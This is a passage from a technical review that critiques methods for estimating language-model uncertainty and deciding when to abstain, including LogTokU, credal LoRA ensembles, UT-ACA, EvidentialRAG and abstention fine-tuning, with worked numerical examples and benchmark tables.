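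It isn't clear that the gain comes from using logits. A group's score equals its share of the samples multiplied by its average energy, so a large group gets a better score than a small one. Semantic agreement uses the same share without logits, but the paper doesn't test it. Part of the gain may also come from scoring the answer instead of the question. The share can't explain the results on questions where all the samples agree, because it is always 1 there, but probabilities might have worked as well as logits on those questions.

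Multiplying shares by logits also makes the score depend on the logits' arbitrary level again. Suppose one answer has 60% of the samples with an average logit of 15, and an answer to another question has 50% with an average of 20. Their scores are −9 and −10, so the second looks more reliable. Adding 20 to every logit leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the scores −21 and −20, which reverses the order. If the logits were negative, a larger share of the samples would make an answer count as less reliable.

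The paper, by the team that developed LogTokU, also compares the group score with the energy of a single answer, a measure it likens to LogTokU. Using the group made the estimates significantly better on both datasets, so several answers hold information that one answer's logits lack.

### Answers that did not turn up in the sample

Ten samples rarely include every answer a model could give. Semantic entropy doesn't account for the missing answers when it rescales the probabilities of the sampled ones to sum to one. Suppose the different answers sampled for one question have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and those for another have 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. After rescaling, both sets become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, so both questions have a semantic entropy of 0.85. Yet the missing answers have a total probability of only 0.10 for the first question, compared with 0.91 for the second.

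Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use Dempster–Shafer theory to account for possible answers that don't appear in the sample. Their method, EVSE, represents these unseen answers as total ignorance, or belief in the set of all possible answers. It also represents partial ignorance, which comes from how the sampled answers relate in meaning. For example, the vague reply "a city in Australia" is compatible with both "Canberra" and "Sydney", so it needn't count wholly as a third answer.

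Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report that this approach significantly improves on existing estimates. It uses evidence more literally than LogTokU does, because it bases belief on answers the model has produced rather than on the level of its logits. However, it can still miss confident errors. If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, at most 0.05 remains for unseen answers, so the estimated uncertainty is still low.

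### Changing the model instead of the answer

All the scores so far come from one set of weights. Another way to look for missing knowledge is to alter the weights and see whether the predictions change. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, do this without any training, for mathematical problems that take several steps:

1. The unaltered model writes a solution.
2. The method adds small random numbers to the weights of the attention layers, confined to a few directions so that the noise is cheap to compute. Repeating this gives several slightly different models.
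3. Each altered model computes its probabilities for every token position in the solution.
4. The method splits the entropy at each position into aleatoric and epistemic parts, using the Bayesian split that Kang and colleagues describe, and adds up each part over all the tokens.

If two altered models give a pair of tokens probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total uncertainty is 0.69, of which 0.37 is epistemic. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 0.69, but none of it is epistemic. This split reflects actual disagreement between predictions, which a Dirichlet distribution from a single pass does not.

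Zhang and colleagues report that the epistemic score identified incorrect solutions better than the baselines did on three mathematical benchmarks, and also helped to choose among candidate solutions. However, a developer has to choose the strength of the noise, which is the same whatever the subject. More noise generally means more disagreement, so the absolute level of epistemic uncertainty depends on this choice, much as it depends on λ in evidential training. Because the score is a sum over tokens, long solutions will also tend to look more uncertain than short ones.

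Manchingal and colleagues train the different models instead. They fine-tune five LoRA adapters on the same data, with different ranks, learning rates and random samples of the examples. For each possible answer, they record the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives it. The model returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible. The method is called credal large language models, after credal sets, which are sets of plausible probability distributions.

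The table shows two invented questions with two main options each.

| Question | Probabilities of A | Probabilities of B | Average for A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.80, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.10, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.70 | commits to A, since 0.60 > 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 | 0.75 | returns A and B, since 0.30 < 0.60 |

An ordinary ensemble, which averages the adapters, would be more confident about the second question, even though one adapter prefers B.

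For free text, the method searches for likely complete answers and keeps every adapter's probability for each one. It also uses the adapters to compare the answers' meanings, and groups two answers together only if all five adapters classify them as equivalent. It adds any probability the search hasn't accounted for to every group's upper limit, because the missing answers could have any meaning. Suppose all five adapters give one meaning 0.60 and another 0.15, which leaves 0.25. The second meaning's upper limit is 0.40, which is below 0.60, so the model commits to the first. If the adapters instead give the two meanings 0.40 and 0.10, which leaves 0.50, the second meaning's upper limit is 0.60. This is above 0.40, so the model doesn't commit. Semantic entropy would be the same in both cases.

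The lowest probability can also serve as an ordinary confidence score. The table gives the AUROC for detecting Gemma-2-9B's errors with this score and with the entropy of the same five adapters after averaging.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | First-token entropy, one model | Averaged adapters | Credal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.709 | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.811 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
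| TriviaQA without passage | 0.723 | 0.729 | 0.777 | 0.833 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.535 | 0.866 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.530 | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.830 |

The averaged adapters are the fairest comparison, because they isolate the effect of keeping the set rather than averaging it. The credal score is clearly better on CoQA and on TriviaQA without a passage, and about equal on the other three. Semantic entropy and first-token entropy come from the original model without fine-tuning, so the adapters' training may partly explain why these two do worse.

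The method also responds to bad evidence. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passages in CoQA with wrong ones, the share of questions on which Gemma committed to an answer fell from 47.6% to 3.6%. The credal score was the best detector of corrupted inputs on all five datasets with Gemma, but with Qwen2.5-7B the ordinary disagreement measure from the same adapters did better.

The five adapters share one pretrained model, so they would probably share a falsehood learned in pretraining. Adding adapters widens the intervals or leaves them unchanged, but it can't reveal an error that all the adapters make. Agreement is also weak evidence of anything beyond the agreement itself. In one test, the Gemma ensemble committed on 97% of harmful requests, by refusing them, but on only 38% of harmless instructions.

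### What each method needs

The choice depends partly on the user's access to the model. If a commercial service returns only text, discrete semantic entropy is the only method in the table that works. The "Passes" column shows the work needed for one answer, and the last column reflects the tests described so far.

| Method | Access needed | Training needed | Passes per answer | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
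| LogTokU | logits | none | one generation | yes, mainly short answers |
| ETN | logits and last hidden state | small added network | one | multiple choice only |
| IB-EDL | weights | fine-tuning | one | multiple choice only |
| Dirichlet student | weights, and a teacher's probabilities | fine-tuning | one | classification only |
| First-token confidence | top 100 token probabilities | none | one generation | short factual answers |
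| Discrete semantic entropy | text only | none, but uses an entailment model | about 11 generations plus entailment checks | yes, mainly short answers |
| Semantic Energy | logits | none | several generations plus grouping | yes, mainly short answers |
| EVSE | sampled answers and their probabilities | none | several generations plus comparison of meanings | yes |
| TokUR | weights | none | one generation plus passes through the altered models | yes, mathematical reasoning |
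| Credal language model | weights | five LoRA adapters | five for multiple choice, and a search with all five adapters for free text | yes, short answers |

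## Can evidential scores tell a model when to abstain or look further?

An uncertainty score prevents errors only if a system acts on it. The system might decline to answer, hold back a doubtful suggestion or fetch more information, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to trigger each action.

### Choosing a threshold

Developers normally choose a threshold on held-out questions whose answers they know. Suppose a model's answers to ten such questions have these uncertainties:

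| Uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

The score ranks the answers well, with an AUROC of 17/21, or 0.81. The next table compares two thresholds with answering every question. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers.

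| Rule | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| Answer if uncertainty is below 0.40 | 70% | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| Answer if uncertainty is below 0.18 | 40% | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The AUROC is the same for all three rules, so the developer can't use it to choose between them. The best rule depends on how serious an error is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention scores zero. The three rules then score 7 − 3c, 6 − c and 4. Answering everything is best when c is below 0.5, the threshold of 0.40 is best when c is between 0.5 and 2, and the threshold of 0.18 is best when c is above 2.

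Ten questions are far too few for this in practice. Even if 30% of answers with scores below 0.18 were wrong in the long run, there would be a 24% chance that four such answers were all right.

A threshold can also fail on new data while the ranking stays intact. If retraining doubled every score in the example, the AUROC would still be 0.81, but a threshold of 0.40 would accept four answers instead of seven. Evidential scores are prone to such shifts because they depend on the level of the logits, the strength of a training penalty or the number of options.

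### When to offer a second label

Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on a related decision, whether to add a second label when classifying the emotions in a tweet. The tweets come from the SemEval-2018 benchmark, and each can have more than one of eleven labels, such as joy, love and pessimism. The model always gives its most probable label and adds the second most probable only when the epistemic uncertainty (EU) at that point in the response is low. A correct second label earns a point, while a wrong one can cancel the point earned by the first. Because the model never declines to answer, this only partly tests abstention.

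The table gives the normalized scores in percent. "One label" and "two labels" are fixed strategies, and the other three decide tweet by tweet.

| Model | One label | Two labels | Top probability | Entropy | LogTokU (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.48 | 77.32 | 78.49 | 79.32 | 85.87 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 74.19 | 73.70 | 74.19 | 74.87 | 86.22 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 69.96 | 64.31 | 69.93 | 69.93 | 76.19 |
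| LLaMA-3 3B | 71.06 | 79.35 | 81.10 | 82.33 | 83.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 79.10 | 91.87 | 93.07 | 94.75 | 97.55 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 77.17 | 83.09 | 83.40 | 84.01 | 89.11 |

LogTokU scored highest on every model. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 1.6 percentage points on the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 to 11.4 on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

The paper doesn't describe any held-out data for choosing the thresholds. It plots each method's running score as more test tweets receive a second label, and marks the highest point on each curve. If the table reports those highest points, it shows what each score could achieve with the best possible threshold, which a user wouldn't know in advance. The baseline results are consistent with this. Each curve runs from one label for every tweet to two labels for every tweet, so its peak should be at least as high as the better of those two fixed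 strategies. The probability and entropy methods never fall more than 0.03 points below the better strategy.

The baselines also seem unfair. According to the paper, the probability method adds a second label when the top probability is high, and the entropy method adds one when entropy is high. These rules are roughly opposite, since a high top probability usually means low entropy. According to the description of the plotted curves, however, every method gave second labels to the least uncertain tweets first, which would reverse the entropy rule.

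Suppose the model gives one tweet probabilities of 0.48 for joy and 0.46 for love, and another 0.95 for joy and 0.02 for love. The first tweet is clearly the better candidate for a second label, but the probability method would start with the second tweet. Ma and colleagues report that the probability-based curves fall at the start, and they conclude that probabilities fail to capture the risk of a second answer. But we would also expect a fall from any rule that starts with the least promising second labels. They did not test the obvious baseline, which is the probability of the second label itself.

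EU may benefit from the same information, because it depends on the average of the largest logits and so falls when the second label's logit is high. With two logits kept, (20, 19) gives an EU of 0.049 and (20, 10) gives 0.063. Softmax separates these cases far more sharply, giving the second label a probability of 0.27 in the first and less than 0.0001 in the second. EU was useful for this decision, but it may have added nothing to an ordinary probability used correctly.

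### Fetching more context

A model working with a very long document can save computation by attending to only a few blocks of text at each step, at the risk of missing the one it needs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UT-ACA*, use an uncertainty detector to decide when to retrieve more:

1. The model writes a provisional token using a small number of blocks.
2. The detector reads the gap between the two largest logits and the model's hidden state, and it also keeps a memory of earlier tokens. It estimates the probability that the token is correct, hallucinated or part of a statement that the information is missing.
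3. If "hallucinated" or "missing" is more probable than "correct", the system deletes the token, retrieves more blocks and writes the token again.
4. Once the system accepts a token, it reduces the number of blocks for the next one.

The training data consist of facts about invented people, which the model can't have memorized, so the detector learns to identify missing context. This is a narrower task than identifying gaps in the model's knowledge.

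The training loss implicitly sets a threshold for Step 3 by giving correct tokens one-twentieth the weight of other tokens. With only two classes, a detector that minimized this loss exactly would request more context once the chance of a bad token passed about 5%.

Zhou and colleagues compared their detector with two simple logit scores and two evidential baselines. The table gives the results in percent, with hallucinated and "missing" tokens counted together as uncertain.

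| Detector | Accuracy | Uncertain tokens caught | Correct tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two logits | 55.5 | 48.1 | 60.9 |
| Spread of the top ten logits | 57.4 | 35.7 | 73.2 |
| Evidential, uncertainty mass | 58.3 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Evidential, expected probability | 70.9 | 74.5 | 68.3 |
| UT-ACA | 83.4 | 89.7 | 81.3 |

The evidential baselines are classifiers trained to label tokens as certain or uncertain. Unlike LogTokU, they do not treat the language model's logits as evidence. Uncertainty mass is an odd score for them because it measures the classifier's doubt about its label. If the classifier has evidence of 38 for "uncertain" and none for "certain", the expected probability of "uncertain" is 39/40, or 0.98, but the uncertainty mass is only 2/40, or 0.05. A threshold on uncertainty mass would accept this token even though the classifier had labeled it uncertain.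 We can therefore learn little from the weak result for uncertainty mass about how well evidence measures what a language model knows.

The expected probability is a fairer baseline, and UT-ACA was 12.6 points more accurate. UT-ACA's third class and its memory account for only a small part of that lead. With two classes its accuracy was 82.7%, and a version that used only the hidden state, without memory, reached 79.0%. However, the detectors may not have been tested on the same tokens, because the figures imply that about 42% of test tokens were uncertain for the other four detectors but only 26% for UT-ACA.

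The full system, UT-ACA, was more accurate than InfLLM, which always retrieves the same number of blocks, especially when both retrieved little context. Zhou and colleagues tested them with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 biographies padded with Wikipedia text to an average of 252,000 tokens. InfLLM reached 51.2% accuracy with 256 tokens of retrieved context, while UT-ACA reached 62.2% with an average of 218. With about 500 tokens, InfLLM reached 72.3% and UT-ACA reached 74.6%. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that these gains are statistically significant.

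The detector's decisions did not transfer perfectly to other tasks. The detector trained on biographies scored 14.4 on a question-answering task from the RULER benchmark, with an average of 108 tokens. After further training on 900 examples built from RULER data, it scored 23.1 with 103 tokens.

### Conflict between sources

More context doesn't help if the sources contradict each other. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, convert these passages into evidence before the model answers:

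1. The system retrieves five passages.
2. A smaller evaluator model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, identifies the answer each passage supports and gives it an evidence score. The system treats different wordings of the same answer as one.
3. The usual Dirichlet formulas turn each passage's scores into belief masses and an uncertainty mass.
4. The system combines the passages one at a time and moves 60% of any conflict between them into the uncertainty mass.
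5. If the final uncertainty is below 0.35, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and from 0.65 it abstains.

Suppose one passage gives 1998 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 2001, each with an evidence score of 8. With two candidate answers, each passage has a belief mass of 0.8 and an uncertainty mass of 0.2. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the shared ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Adding 60% of the conflict to the shared ignorance gives a combined uncertainty of about 0.42, so the model reports the disagreement. Dempster's original rule would discard the conflict and rescale the rest, giving an uncertainty of 0.11, so the model would answer directly.

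The result can depend on the order of the passages. With a third passage that says 1998 and also has a score of 8, the order 1998, 2001, 1998 gives a final uncertainty of 0.22, and the model answers directly. The same passages in the order 1998, 1998, 2001 give 0.47, and the model reports a disagreement.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions from the CRAG benchmark whose sources were ambiguous or contradictory. Naive RAG passes the retrieved text straight to the model. Self-RAG critiques the passages and its own answers, and Corrective RAG tries to correct for retrieved passages that look poor. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that abstentions contain no hallucinations.

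| System | Hallucinations, all responses | Abstentions | Hallucinations when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 68.4% | 5.2% | 72% |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 18.4% | 64% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 25.1% | 60% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 39.2% | 57% |

The share of responses containing hallucinations was 10.5 percentage points lower for EvidentialRAG than for Corrective RAG, mostly because EvidentialRAG answered fewer questions. If Corrective RAG had abstained on 39.2% of questions and been no more accurate on the rest, its share would have fallen to about 37%.

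Hossain and colleagues argue that the gain doesn't come only from refusing more often, and point to a factuality score that rose from 38.5 to 47.1. The system also acknowledged conflicts properly in 51.2% of cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG, and its ECE was 12.2 points, compared with 15.4. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning but involve no conflict, it abstained less often than Corrective RAG, on 5.2% of questions compared with 12.5%.

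They chose the thresholds on validation data, as they should, but their test of other thresholds gave a strange result. Raising the pair from 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced abstentions from 39.2% to 28.4% and hallucinations from 34.8% to 32.1%. Answering more questions should not remove errors from the answers the system was already giving. The paper calls this pattern the expected trade-off, even though both rates improved.

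EvidentialRAG takes its evidence from the evaluator's reading of the passages, not from the logits of the model that writes the answer. It doesn't use an evidential loss either, although the paper's full title mentions evidential deep learning. Its results therefore concern disagreement between documents. Evidence does accumulate somewhat like a count here, since in the bridge example a second passage that agrees with the first lowers the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.04. But the uncertainty would fall even if the second passage were a copy of the first.

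### Training a model to abstain

Another approach is to train the model to abstain. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, sampled ten answers to each training question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and calculated their semantic entropy. When the entropy was above a threshold, they set the target response to "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target was the model's usual answer. This method requires no answer key. It needs repeated sampling only during training, and the fine-tuned model generates one response per question, which removes much of the speed advantage that evidential scores have over semantic entropy.

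Tjandra and colleagues measure the result with the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). For D questions, of which the model answers C correctly and I incorrectly,

AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

A perfect model has an AED of 0, a model that answers everything wrongly has an AED of 1, and one that always abstains has an AED of 0.71. In the earlier ten-question example, the AED is 0.30 for answering everything, 0.29 for the threshold of 0.40 and 0.42 for the threshold of 0.18. The metric therefore has a built-in assumption about how serious an error is.

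They trained a model at each of nine thresholds and kept the one with the lowest AED on held-out questions. The comparison includes two earlier methods, R-Tuning, which teaches a model to abstain on questions it got wrong, and R-Tuning-U, which uses the entropy of the exact wordings of the model's answers.

| Answer length | Test questions | Original model | Semantic entropy | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
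|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | training dataset | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 |
| Sentence | other datasets | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 |
| Few words | training dataset | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| Few words | other datasets | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 |

Semantic entropy had the lowest AED in every row, but it improved on the original model by only 4% to 10%. The paper's headline reduction of 30.1% is relative to R-Tuning-U, which was much worse than no fine-tuning on sentence-length answers. The rows for other datasets are more reliable, because the held-out questions from the training dataset were also used to choose the threshold. The results in the table use Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge whether answers mean the same thing. When a smaller entailment model was used instead, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original on sentence-length answers.

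An and Xu (2025) retested the method in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* and found a much more serious problem. Their own method, FISCORE, uses reinforcement learning and scores each answer separately. The model samples ten answers and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". It is rewarded for "sure" if at least five of the ten share that answer's meaning, and for "unsure" if fewer do. If six answers name Canberra and three name Sydney, the model is rewarded for marking the Canberra answers "sure" and the Sydney answers "unsure", whereas semantic entropy gives the whole question one score. FISCORE also rewards correct answers, so it needs an answer key.

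They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested it on Pararel and three other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. One column shows a variant that uses semantic entropy with reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Initial model | Semantic entropy, fine-tuning | Semantic entropy, reinforcement learning | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 48.8 | 45.9 | 35.1 | 59.4 |
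| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 24.0 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 9.4 | 13.0 | 21.7 |
| SciQ | 65.3 | 9.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |

A learned habit of abstaining can evidently transfer to new datasets as badly as a numerical threshold. The fine-tuned model lost few correct answers by abstaining on Pararel but most of them everywhere else, which makes it nearly useless on SciQ. Semantic entropy can't be the whole cause, because the variant with reinforcement learning kept far more correct answers on SciQ and TriviaQA. Tjandra and colleagues had seen improvements on new datasets, but they trained on ordinary questions, which were probably closer to their test questions than Pararel's fill-in-the-blank prompts were to An and Xu's.

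### Free-text answers

None of these experiments sets a threshold on the answering model's own evidence and then measures errors and abstentions in free-text answers. The closest figures come from Semantic Energy, which combines raw logits with sampling. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, Semantic Energy's threshold for accepting 95% of correct answers would keep 57 right answers and 26 to 30 wrong ones, so the error rate would fall from 40% to between 31% and 34%. The corresponding error rate for semantic entropy would be between 33% and 36%.

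To test LogTokU directly, researchers would choose a threshold on one set of questions, apply it to another, and compare the error rate with that of first-token confidence at the same coverage.
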